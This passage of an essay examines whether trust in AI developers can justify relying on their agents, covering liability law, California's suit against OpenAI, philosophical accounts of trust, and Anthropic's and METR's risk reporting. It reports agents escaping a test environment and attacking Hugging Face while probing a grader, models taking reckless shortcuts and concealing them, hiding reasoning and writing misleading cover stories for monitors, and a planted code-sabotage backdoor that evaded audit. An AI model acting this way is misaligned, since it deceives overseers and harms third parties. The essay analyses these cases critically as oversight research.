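The comparison also raises the question of who the owner is. Animal law mostly holds the keeper liable rather than the breeder, and the keeper of an email agent might be the developer, the deployer or the architect. If her agent sends a client's confidential plans to a competitor, the client will probably complain to her first. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that the company hosting a model and the user might be jointly and severally liable, which would let an injured person recover the full amount from either.

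Porcaro's suggestion draws on a related rule about activities that are dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with dynamite. In these cases, courts do not ask what precautions the defendant took. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) traces the rule to an 1868 British case about a person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes". A landowner's new reservoir had burst through disused mine shafts he did not know about and flooded a neighbour's mine. He had to pay, although he had not foreseen the flood and had not been careless himself.

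An AI model that escapes a sealed test environment resembles the water in that reservoir. The architect's agent is harder to fit under the rule. Porcaro notes that courts have traditionally applied it to physical injury and property damage, whereas the architect has lost confidence and perhaps some income. The rule also excludes activities in common use, and using an email assistant may well be one. She might do better with a claim for breach of contract, negligence or a defective product. Product liability can also be strict, and people have begun to bring such claims against AI companies. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, claims strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn.

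### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. The case could show how far a court accepts that releasing or running an unpredictable system is a foreseeable risk. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges both that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims are consistent, because OpenAI could know that powerful agents in a weak test environment might attack somebody without knowing which company they would attack.

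The state makes three main accusations:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- It misled customers and the public by telling them that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

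The second accusation is closest to a charge of betrayal. If OpenAI promised close oversight and did not provide it, it broke a commitment it could have kept without predicting what its agents would do. The third accusation concerns the duty to give an account. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

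The suit rests on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it found that both had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, they would total $5 billion.

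OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He cited its published technical and independent reports, as well as its stronger safeguards, and said it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

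The point about other laboratories is only a partial defense of OpenAI. If competent developers everywhere have the same problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it could foresee a problem that every laboratory has identified. A shared problem would also strengthen the case for liability without fault, which exists for risks that remain when everyone takes reasonable care.

Hindsight may work against OpenAI. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that use autonomous systems that jurors may see an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Almost any accident looks predictable once people know where to look for the warnings. But OpenAI's staff had seen several warnings before the attack, so the state doesn't have to rely on hindsight alone.

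Bonta dismisses the idea of a responsibility gap. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." But his suit does not test liability without fault, because he accuses OpenAI of knowing about the danger and failing to act. Florida's broader suit over ChatGPT does include a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

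The California case is at an early stage, and the state's claims remain unproven. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, and no ruling had been reported by the end of that month.

### What answerability restores

California's suit would do little for Hugging Face directly, since the state is not seeking damages on its behalf. A rule that made developers pay for the harm their agents cause would give injured people a claim of their own. It would help the architect even if the developer was not at fault, and her client even though he never agreed to her using an agent. The company would also owe her something after a failure it did not foresee, so she would still have something to trust it to do.

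Such a rule also gives developers a financial reason to take care. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $40 million of harm, and a test costing $1 million would find the flaw half the time. The expected harm is $4 million without the test and $2 million with it. A developer that has to pay for the harm saves money by running the test, while one that doesn't has to be conscientious enough to spend the $1 million anyway. If the architect knows that her developer is liable, she can therefore be more confident that it runs such tests, even if she knows little about its character.

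If no existing test can find the flaw, the same liability does not change the 10 per cent chance. The developer can still reduce the expected harm by releasing the model to fewer people at first, limiting what the agent may do or delaying the release, and it can buy insurance for the remaining risk. These measures limit the damage from a surprise or change who pays for it, but they do not make the agent's behaviour easier to predict.

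If a company accepts liability for its agent, the architect therefore has a reason to use it where money can repair the damage. For example, a refund would be enough if the agent ordered the wrong tiles.

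## Whether greater autonomy moves trust from the maker to the machine

The agent chose the wrong tiles, no matter who pays for them. As agents make more of these choices, the architect's claim that she trusts only the company sounds increasingly odd. She may come to feel that she trusts the agent, much as someone who hired a law firm for its reputation comes to trust the solicitor who handles her affairs. The argument against proxy trust also concludes that trust in the makers justifies less reliance on a system as it becomes more autonomous. Whether that is true depends on what "autonomy" means.

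### Three kinds of autonomy

People call a system autonomous if it does any of these things:

- chooses its own steps towards a goal that somebody gave it, as when the architect types "clear my inbox" and the agent settles on forty actions
- changes its own behaviour through learning after release, as when the agent keeps notes on how she answers each client and acts on them
- pursues goals of its own, which neither its developer nor its user gave it

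A system can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and little of the others. For example, a chess program may choose every move without learning from the game, while a spam filter that only sorts mail may learn from every message its user deletes.

Letting an AI choose its own steps weakens proxy trust the least. The developer trained the model that makes all forty choices, so the developer's care or carelessness affects each one. A long run therefore weakens proxy trust only because it gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

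Long runs also change what the user has to judge. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, points out that when an agent sends an email, its user must ask whether it should have been sent at all, as well as whether it is correct. A capable agent can still overstep what its user authorised. For example, a perfectly worded email accepting a builder's quotation would be a failure if the architect had meant to think about the price overnight.

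Learning after release does more to weaken trust based on the developer, because the developer tested the agent it shipped but did not choose the experiences that later change it. Suppose a good developer's agent starts out 39 percentage points more likely than a bad developer's to get through a week without a serious mistake, and each month of learning preserves nine-tenths of the difference. After a year the difference is 39 × 0.9^12, or about 11 points. The architect's good opinion of the company is then less than a third as useful for predicting the agent's behavior as it was on the first day.

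A developer can slow this decay by limiting what the agent may learn or by testing it again. It also matters how deeply the agent can change itself. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) note that an agent may adapt by changing the value of one variable or by rewriting its own program. They think users can reasonably have more confidence in an agent whose program is fixed. The architect's agent is closer to the first kind, because only its notes change. A mistaken note could still do harm, for instance by recording that a client did not mind who saw his drawings.

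The argument is strongest against a system with goals of its own. If a kind and careful developer makes a system that pursues something else, the developer's kindness can affect what the system does only through the power to stop or correct it. It is doubtful that any present system has such goals. Manzini and colleagues say that assistants are not obviously the kind of thing that can have intentions. When Anthropic's models broke into real systems, the company found no goal beyond the exercise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case, because nobody had asked them to investigate the grader. But they were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them, so their behaviour looks more like an extreme case of choosing the steps towards an assigned goal.

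A system with its own goals would also give a reason to doubt premise 1, which says that an AI system cannot be a genuine trustee. Karen Jones limited trust to things with wills, but she allowed that some of these might be artificial. The more a machine had its own purposes, the less obvious it would be that people could trust only its makers. Both premises might still hold, because a system can have goals without having good will or being answerable to others. It could pursue its purposes firmly enough to defeat its developer's intentions and still not understand what it owed to anyone. People who relied on it could then trust neither the system nor its makers for its conduct.

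### Trust in the assistant as well as its developer

Manzini and colleagues argue that users of advanced assistants place trust in both the assistant and its developer, and should look for competence and alignment in each. They use "alignment" to mean a fit with the user's values and interests. A user's trust in an assistant is justified if the assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with her. This requires a developer with the skill to make the assistant competent, and the skill, motives and commitments to make it aligned.

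In one example, a developer fine-tunes a medical assistant on an internet forum where people without medical training discuss their health. The developer may mean well, but the assistant gives persuasive and unsafe advice. In another, a holiday assistant steers its user towards airlines and hotels that have paid to be recommended. It does what its developer designed it to do, but the developer's interests conflict with the user's. Someone deciding whether to trust an assistant would have to check both the developer's motives and whether the assistant follows the developer's intentions, because either check alone would miss one of these problems.

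As an assistant gains agency, its own alignment becomes more of a separate question, because it can depart from what its user wants at more points. A long task can go wrong because the assistant cannot safely carry out one of its steps, or because it misread the instruction at the start. Assistants will also have to deal with one another. Manzini and colleagues describe two assistants competing for access to the same ticket-booking service, where one commits to a course of action first and forces the other to accept a worse one. If the architect's agent bargains with a client's agent over Thursday's meeting, the outcome depends partly on a system that her company neither trained nor tested.

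Manzini and colleagues' claim is normative, because it concerns when trust is justified and not how people feel. Justified trust in the assistant still requires the developer to have the right skill and motives, but these are not enough. The claim also conflicts with premise 1 less than it seems to, because they grant that an AI system lacks motives and commitments and so cannot truly betray anyone. Expecting an assistant to be aligned then means predicting how it will behave. The architect therefore relies on the assistant and trusts the company, and she needs separate evidence for each.

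### How much agency a machine seems to have

Vanneste and Puranam, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, offer a descriptive theory of how people's trust shifts between designers and machines. It depends on how agentic an AI seems, meaning how far it appears to think, plan and act. They propose that apparent agency affects trust in three ways:

- An AI that seems more agentic will also seem more capable, as will its designer, and this raises trust.
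- People will give more weight to the AI's own trustworthiness and less to its designer's.
- People will expect a failure to hurt more, because it will feel more like a betrayal, and this lowers trust.

Making a machine seem more agentic can therefore raise or lower people's trust in it overall.

*Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article about the theory, compares the shift from designer to machine to a puppet whose strings become harder to notice as it grows more animated. Systems that learn from data seem especially agentic because they are less predictable than older programs, and because users are more likely to assume a system has agency when they cannot follow how it reached its conclusion. If this is right, the opacity that limits a developer's understanding also draws users' attention away from the developer.

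But a maker can still control a machine when nobody notices the control, so the theory cannot settle whom people ought to trust. If the company gave the email agent a name, a warm voice and a habit of saying it thought the architect would prefer Tuesday, she might think more about the agent's character and less about the company's, even though the agent still chose her appointments in the same way.

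The most direct test of the theory is *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024), which reports four randomised experiments on how far people's trust in an AI's creator carries over to the AI. Less trust carried over when the AI was more autonomous or when users could steer it, and more carried over when the creator could steer it. These results fit the prediction that designers matter less to people as machines become more independent, though autonomy is not quite the same as apparent agency.

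The reactions that Saffarizadeh and colleagues found also seem fairly sensible. A maker's care affects a system partly through control, so it is reasonable for trust in the maker to carry over more to the machine when the maker has more control. If the architect writes the agent's rules herself, its conduct depends more on her rules and less on the company's judgement.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It reports that humanlike design made people more likely to see an AI as human, but affected trust differently in different parts of the world. The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the AI. They also gave each participant 100 points, which converted into money, and let them send any number to the AI, which received three times that number and decided how many to return. A participant who sent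 60 and got 90 back would finish with 130. The researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points.

Mixed results are roughly what we would expect if apparent agency both attracts trust and makes people fear betrayal. But the game involved only the participant and the AI, so it cannot show whether trust had moved from the designer to the AI.

### The case for keeping the makers central

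Grodzinsky and colleagues think that research on trust in artificial agents focuses too much on the agents and the people who encounter them, and that the people who design, build and deploy the agents are crucial to any account of such trust. They look for predictability and reliability in the agent, but think that honesty and benevolence, if present at all, belong to its designer.

Grodzinsky and colleagues support this with the example of robots.txt, a small file that website owners use to ask automated search programs to keep out of parts of a site. Nothing forces a program to comply, but a 2007 study found the file on more than 38 per cent of the websites examined, so many owners apparently expected compliance. They suggest that the owners trusted the programmers and extended this trust to the programs. When programs ignored the file, some owners tried to shame the people who had deployed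 them.

The owners' trust made sense because a programmer who wanted to respect the file could write a rule that made the program follow it. A developer that wants an agent to leave a client's locked calendar alone has to train it to do so, which makes the behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it. The example is therefore better evidence that people hold makers responsible than that having good makers is enough to justify trust.

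Moving trust away from the makers too readily is also risky. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complain that companies market AI as trustworthy while describing it as beyond its creators' control once it has left the shop floor. A company that made both claims would be asking people to trust it as they would trust an architect, while declining in advance to live up to that trust.

Grodzinsky et al. and Manzini et al. can both be right, because makers can remain responsible for a machine after their good character stops being a reliable guide to what it will do. Grodzinsky et al. argued in 2008 that a designer keeps strong responsibility even for an agent that can rewrite itself, but they did not suggest that such an agent would be safe to use.

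### A parent and a grown child

Suppose the architect has trusted her neighbour for twenty years, and the neighbour has a son. When he is eight, he brings round a spare key. The architect is trusting his mother, who chose the errand, told him what to do and is watching from the gate. When he is sixteen, he feeds the architect's cat for a week. The architect still relies partly on his mother, who raised him and is next door if he forgets. When he is thirty, he is an electrician in another town, and the architect needs someone to rewire her house.

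His mother's good character is now only a weak reason to hire him. She no longer directs his work and cannot correct it, and other people and his own choices have shaped him since he left home. The architect can also find better evidence about him, such as his licence and his customers' opinions. If the wiring catches fire, he will have to answer for it, not his mother.

But independence alone does not make his mother's character irrelevant. Suppose careful electricians botch 1 job in 100 and careless ones botch 10 in 100. Suppose also that 90 per cent of electricians with good parents are careful, compared with 50 per cent of the rest.

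| What the architect knows about the son's work | Chance his next job goes well if his mother is a good parent | Chance if she is not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.1% | 94.5% | 3.6 points |
| He has done 50 jobs without a fault | 98.99% | 98.92% | 0.07 points |

He is equally independent in both rows. His mother's character matters much less in the second because the architect has learned about him directly and no longer needs to guess what he is like from his mother.

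Trusting a parent stops being a useful reason to trust the child once the child's own record provides better evidence. It would also stop being a reason if the parent's character did not affect how the child turned out, and this would be much more worrying if the child had no record either.

AI agents have not reached that point, since Anthropic's training choices did affect how recklessly Mythos 5 behaved. A developer that hosts an agent can also stop it, retrain it and run it through thousands of trial tasks, which a mother cannot do with her thirty-year-old son. And the agent's record is weaker evidence than the electrician's, because a company can replace a model overnight, while an electrician who has done 50 sound jobs is still the same man on the next one. The developer's character therefore stays relevant for longer than a parent's. A model with public weights is more like the son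 who has left home, because its developer cannot call it back.

The comparison does not hold for the transfer of trust. By thirty the son has a conscience, a reputation and money of his own, so the architect can trust him instead of his mother, and sue him if necessary. The agent has no money to pay the architect and, if Ryan is right, does not understand what it owes her. Greater autonomy can therefore weaken proxy trust, because the developer has less influence over the agent, without making the agent able to take the developer's place.

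### Trusting the machine directly

Some philosophers would object that premise 1 is false because people can trust machines directly. A capability that nobody designed is a good test of their accounts. Suppose the architect's agent can tell, from the tone and timing of emails, which of her clients are running out of money. Nobody trained it to do this or expected it to. It starts giving those clients later appointments.

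In Nickel's own theory, the entitlement account, someone who trusts a thing to perform in a certain way thinks the performance is worth relying on and also considers herself entitled to it. He argues that people must have an attitude like this towards artefacts because they get angry with cars that won't start. If they had only predicted that the car would start, they would have reason to be puzzled when it didn't, but not angry.

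An entitlement in this sense is more than a prediction but less than a right against another person. A gambler who bets on heads has no good reason to be angry with a coin that lands tails, but she might fairly be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine refuses, because a coin is supposed to work as money but isn't supposed to land on any particular side. For artefacts, such entitlements rest first on what the artefact is for, including what people made, advertised and sold it to do.

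Nobody made or sold the agent to spot clients in financial trouble. The architect can predict that it will spot them, but on this account she is not entitled to that, and if it misses one she has no complaint, like the gambler. She does have a complaint about the appointments, because the agent is supposed to arrange those as she would wish. It is less clear whether she has one if the agent only records guesses about her clients' debts in its notes. If the company later advertised the ability, she would become entitled to it even though the machine had not changed. Much of what she is entitled to expect from the machine therefore depends on what its makers have undertaken to provide.

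Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts acquire obligations from their functions. A heart ought to pump blood in the same sense, though it has no good will. An artefact can have a design function, which comes from its designer's intentions, and an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the function of cutting partly because earlier knives cut well, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist.

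Simion and Kelp think that judging an AI by its designer's intentions would sometimes set the standard too low. If a flawed design left a cancer-detecting AI unable to recognise the simplest tumours, the AI would be working as designed, but it would still be supposed to recognise them.

This makes their account more promising for abilities that nobody intended. If users benefited for some years from the agent's ability to spot clients in trouble, and this helped explain why the company kept it, the agent would acquire a function and an obligation to perform it well. But it would acquire the function only after a history of success, and the architect has to decide what to do about the ability when it first appears.

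Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, questions what counts as success. YouTube's recommendation system survives because it keeps people watching, which brings in advertising money. If its function is to keep people watching, then on Simion and Kelp's account it is fully trustworthy as long as it does so, even if it uses conspiracy theories to hold their attention. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only functions of representing things accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. But then AlphaCode, which was built to write useful programs, would not count as trustworthy either. The architect's agent probably wouldn't, since its work is mostly practical.

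The same difficulty could arise with flattery. If OpenAI had kept the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because people liked it, the model might have acquired the function of flattering them, and with it an obligation to flatter. Simion and Kelp could reply that success has to benefit users, not just please them. Somebody would then have to judge what benefits users, and could not do so from popularity alone.

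In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) build judgements of this sort into the idea of trustworthy AI. They treat trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. Both involve reliability but require something more, and both matter because the person who trusts is vulnerable. Between people, the further requirement is usually good will or a moral obligation, while for an AI system it is ethically important features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. For example, some skin-cancer detectors work much worse on dark skin, which a high average accuracy can hide.

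The architect could therefore criticise her agent for treating poorer clients unfairly, whether or not anybody had designed it to. This is an advantage over accounts based on function. But somebody has to check a system for fairness, and people don't check abilities they haven't noticed. Zanotti and colleagues set aside AI with motives of its own as conjecture, so they don't address the kind of autonomy that would most weaken proxy trust.

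Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as partly a choice of which concept of trust to adopt. He finds no decisive reason to restrict trust to agents or to extend it to machines, but he thinks critics of direct trust have overlooked a drawback of their view. If people cannot trust machines, they cannot distrust them either, and can only decline to rely on them. Yet someone with little choice about using a large company's technology may need to stay suspicious of it and say so. Viehoff also cites evidence that people willing to judge whether AI is trustworthy are no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible, which weakens Ryan's worry that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies avoid blame.

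Distrust suits capabilities that nobody designed, because the architect can be wary of an agent without knowing what it might do. Viehoff adds that openly trusting or distrusting a product can encourage its designers to meet higher standards, much as trusting a teenager can make him more trustworthy. In the agent's case, though, the designers respond to the trust or distrust, whereas the teenager responds himself.

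These accounts can help the architect decide when to complain, how to judge an ability she has discovered, and when to stay on guard, but they don't give her a reason to expect the agent to use an unplanned ability well.

### Relying on the machine without trusting it

She could stop trusting the agent, directly or through its makers, and just rely on it as she relies on her boiler. Ryan recommends roughly this. Koskinen calls reliance on an opaque system blind, but careful testing answers part of that objection.

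Manzini and colleagues raise a different problem. Philosophers who separate reliance from trust usually hold that people rely on a thing because it has behaved predictably in the past, but AI systems often lack this regularity. The agent may therefore be too unpredictable to rely on, so the architect cannot assume that reliance is justified where trust is not.

How serious this irregularity is depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose two agents each mishandle 2 per cent of the architect's messages over a year. One makes its mistakes at random, so she can expect about eight in every 400 messages, check a sample each week, and keep the agent away from work where one mistake in fifty would be too many. The other makes no mistakes until a new kind of message arrives, and then mishandles every message of that kind. She could not have predicted this from its record. The model that gave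 bad advice about making money only when the question concerned the maritime industry was irregular in this way.

An agent that only chooses its own steps can behave consistently enough on average for its record to be useful evidence, if its tasks stay much the same. If it keeps learning after release, that evidence goes out of date. If it has goals of its own, a good record could be misleading, because a system that behaved well only to avoid correction would stop once correction was no longer a threat.

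Manzini and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty makes it appropriate to speak of trust in AI, because every trusting relationship involves uncertainty. That may explain why using an agent feels like trusting someone. But uncertainty creates a need for trust without providing a reason for it. They also report the view that people who cannot form beliefs about the other party's motives should depend on assurances and guarantees instead of trust.

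The architect can get a little of that assurance by checking the agent's work herself. For most of it, including how the agent behaved on thousands of tasks she will never see, she has to ask the company. Even if she stops relying on the company for how the agent behaves, she still has to decide whether to believe what the company tells her about the agent.

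## Trusting developers to be careful and candid about what they do not know

The architect might believe what the company tells her even if it cannot promise that her agent will behave. The company's staff can admit that they don't know everything the model will do and still promise to test it, limit what customers may use it for, report surprises and hold it back if the tests worry them. They can keep these promises without foreseeing what the model will do, because the promises are about their own actions.

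The best defence of proxy trust is that it only requires developers to be careful and candid about what they do not know, which a company can do. This also fits Hawley's account of trust, since care and candour are commitments that a company can keep or break.

### A guide without a map

Suppose a client hires a mountain guide, and on the first morning he tells her that he has no map and doesn't know the way. She can now plan around his ignorance by choosing the gentler valley, packing food for an extra night and insisting on turning back at noon. She can also follow him wherever they could retrace their steps. But she would be foolish to take his honesty as a reason to follow him across a glacier in fog, since it is a reason to believe him when he says he doesn't know the way.

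She also needs him to notice danger when he sees it. Suppose that one slope in ten is dangerous and that he never raises a false alarm. If he says nothing about a slope, the chance that it is dangerous is

0.1 × (1 − n × r) / (1 − 0.1 × n × r),

where n is the share of dangers he notices and r is the share of those that he mentions.

| Share of dangers he notices | Chance of danger when he is silent, if he mentions half of what he notices | The same, if he mentions everything he notices |
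|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 1.1% |

How much a guide's candour helps depends on how much the guide notices. Similarly, an AI company's silence about a model reassures people only if the company looks hard for trouble and reports what it finds.

### What Anthropic admitted about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of the defence because the company tries to state in them what it doesn't know. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) appeared on 7 April, the day the company announced Mythos Preview, the model it held back because of its skill at attacking software. The update assesses only whether the model, working inside a powerful organisation, might act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by tampering with safety research. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Anthropic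 concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire her for harder climbs. Similarly, Anthropic's staff gave a more reliable model more freedom and watched it less closely.

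In the update, Anthropic admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The most important admission concerns early versions of the model, which sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and in rare cases seemed to cover up what they had done. The most worrying cases occurred while Anthropic's own staff were using the model for complicated work under monitoring, and the company's tests had not produced them. Anthropic acknowledges that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first let staff use the model. It had seen loosely similar behaviour in training but could not tell what this would lead to in real work.

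Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. All the severe incidents it knew of involved versions from before its most effective changes. Some outside customers had used those versions too.

Anthropic also admitted that a technical error had given the scoring software access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it does, which would make the reasoning less reliable. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not know how much difference this had made.

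The company also reported that its audit had failed to detect a model its researchers had deliberately trained as a test. The model was trained to start putting flaws into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic took this as confirmation that its audits can miss behaviour that rarely appears in the situations they cover.

The architect learns very little from the overall rating, since accidentally sending a drawing to the wrong client would count as an honest mistake. She can learn more from the account of reckless shortcuts, because an agent that will do almost anything to finish a task might also override a client's locked calendar. She also learns something about the company from the update, since the company found its own tests inadequate and published that finding.

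### METR's review

In August Anthropic published its second general risk report, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways this rating could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognise tests more often, than the company believed.

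Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

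The reason for a low rating matters because it determines how long the rating will last. Anthropic's April update treats harm as something a model must first attempt and then carry off, so

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

To use invented figures, suppose nobody can rule out a 20 per cent chance that a model would attempt serious sabotage, but the model is so limited that only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. The chance of harm is then at most 0.02 per cent. If a successor has the same inclinations but would succeed one time in ten, the upper limit rises to 2 per cent. This is why someone who accepted METR's verdict in October should not carry it over to the next model. Anthropic had similarly written in April that its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

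The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it but did neither, and they changed no conclusions after hearing its comments. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and METR thought after reading them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had therefore been more candid with its reviewers than with the public.

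METR had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. In March, METR (2026) warned that the company's alignment tests of Opus 4.6 might be less informative because the model could recognise them as tests. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

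METR had much wider access for two assessments published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where the missing evidence mattered.

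That explanation is reasonable, but it means readers have to trust METR as well as Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that readers shouldn't expect much from METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

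METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings suggests that these ties have not made it deferential. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can tell the public that a risk report is inadequate but cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Still, the architect mainly wants to know whether the company's statements are true, and a reviewer without power can help her with that as long as it doesn't keep quiet to stay on good terms with the company.

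### What insiders say

Employees see more than any outside reviewer, and some have gone public. The best-known is Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council, along with other former employees of leading AI companies. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that he complained that the companies move fast and fix things later, a habit that might suit a photo-sharing app but not technology this powerful. According to AFP's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), he also said the companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

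Coxon thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI if development continues on its current path. This doesn't contradict METR's best guess, because METR was judging the models Anthropic had in July, while Coxon was predicting where the whole industry would end up.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the same hearing that their systems were already improving people's lives and that their companies were intensely focused on safety. But they could not say how large the worst-case risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*; Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

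In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, so she wants companies to publish their evidence. A company that admits it has no figure for the risk is probably being honest, but the admission also gives people less reason to rely on its description of the risk as "low".

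Unnamed insiders go further. In November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for *AI employees sound alarm*, an article on the news site Axios. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading cover story for the people monitoring them. Some of the sources feared that executives would put profits before safety.

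If the sources are right about hidden reasoning, part of the April assessment will not hold for newer models. Anthropic had been moderately confident that its monitoring would catch Mythos Preview, partly because the model was poor at keeping secrets. In one set of tests, it completed a forbidden side task unnoticed only about 3.8 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length, although earlier models had almost never done so.

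The two kinds of testimony deserve different weight. Lawmakers could question Coxon in public, and he has risked his reputation on what he told them, though he has left the companies and now campaigns for regulation. Axios's sources may know more about the latest models, but readers cannot tell what each of them saw or whether they reached their views independently.

Some people at the top have said similar things under their own names. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who in September repeated a warning by Amodei that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The companies did not deny the danger in their replies to Axios either. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost.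 Both sides seem to agree that the problem is serious. They disagree about whether executives will act on it when that is expensive, which is what someone who trusts a company's caution most needs to know.

### Commercial pressure on candour

The first weakness of the defence is that a company loses money when it delays a model and may lose customers when it describes the model's faults. The people who decide how much to disclose also benefit from disclosing less. They can do this without lying, by choosing a milder word, cutting an example or describing an incident before they have understood it.

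*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin of conduct by Anthropic that he thinks is hard to reconcile with its promises. One item is a letter to Congress in which the company wrote that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in the test set-up, a claim it later walked back. Another is the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on catastrophic risk. Calvin says that in this version Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risk, whether or not other companies did the same.

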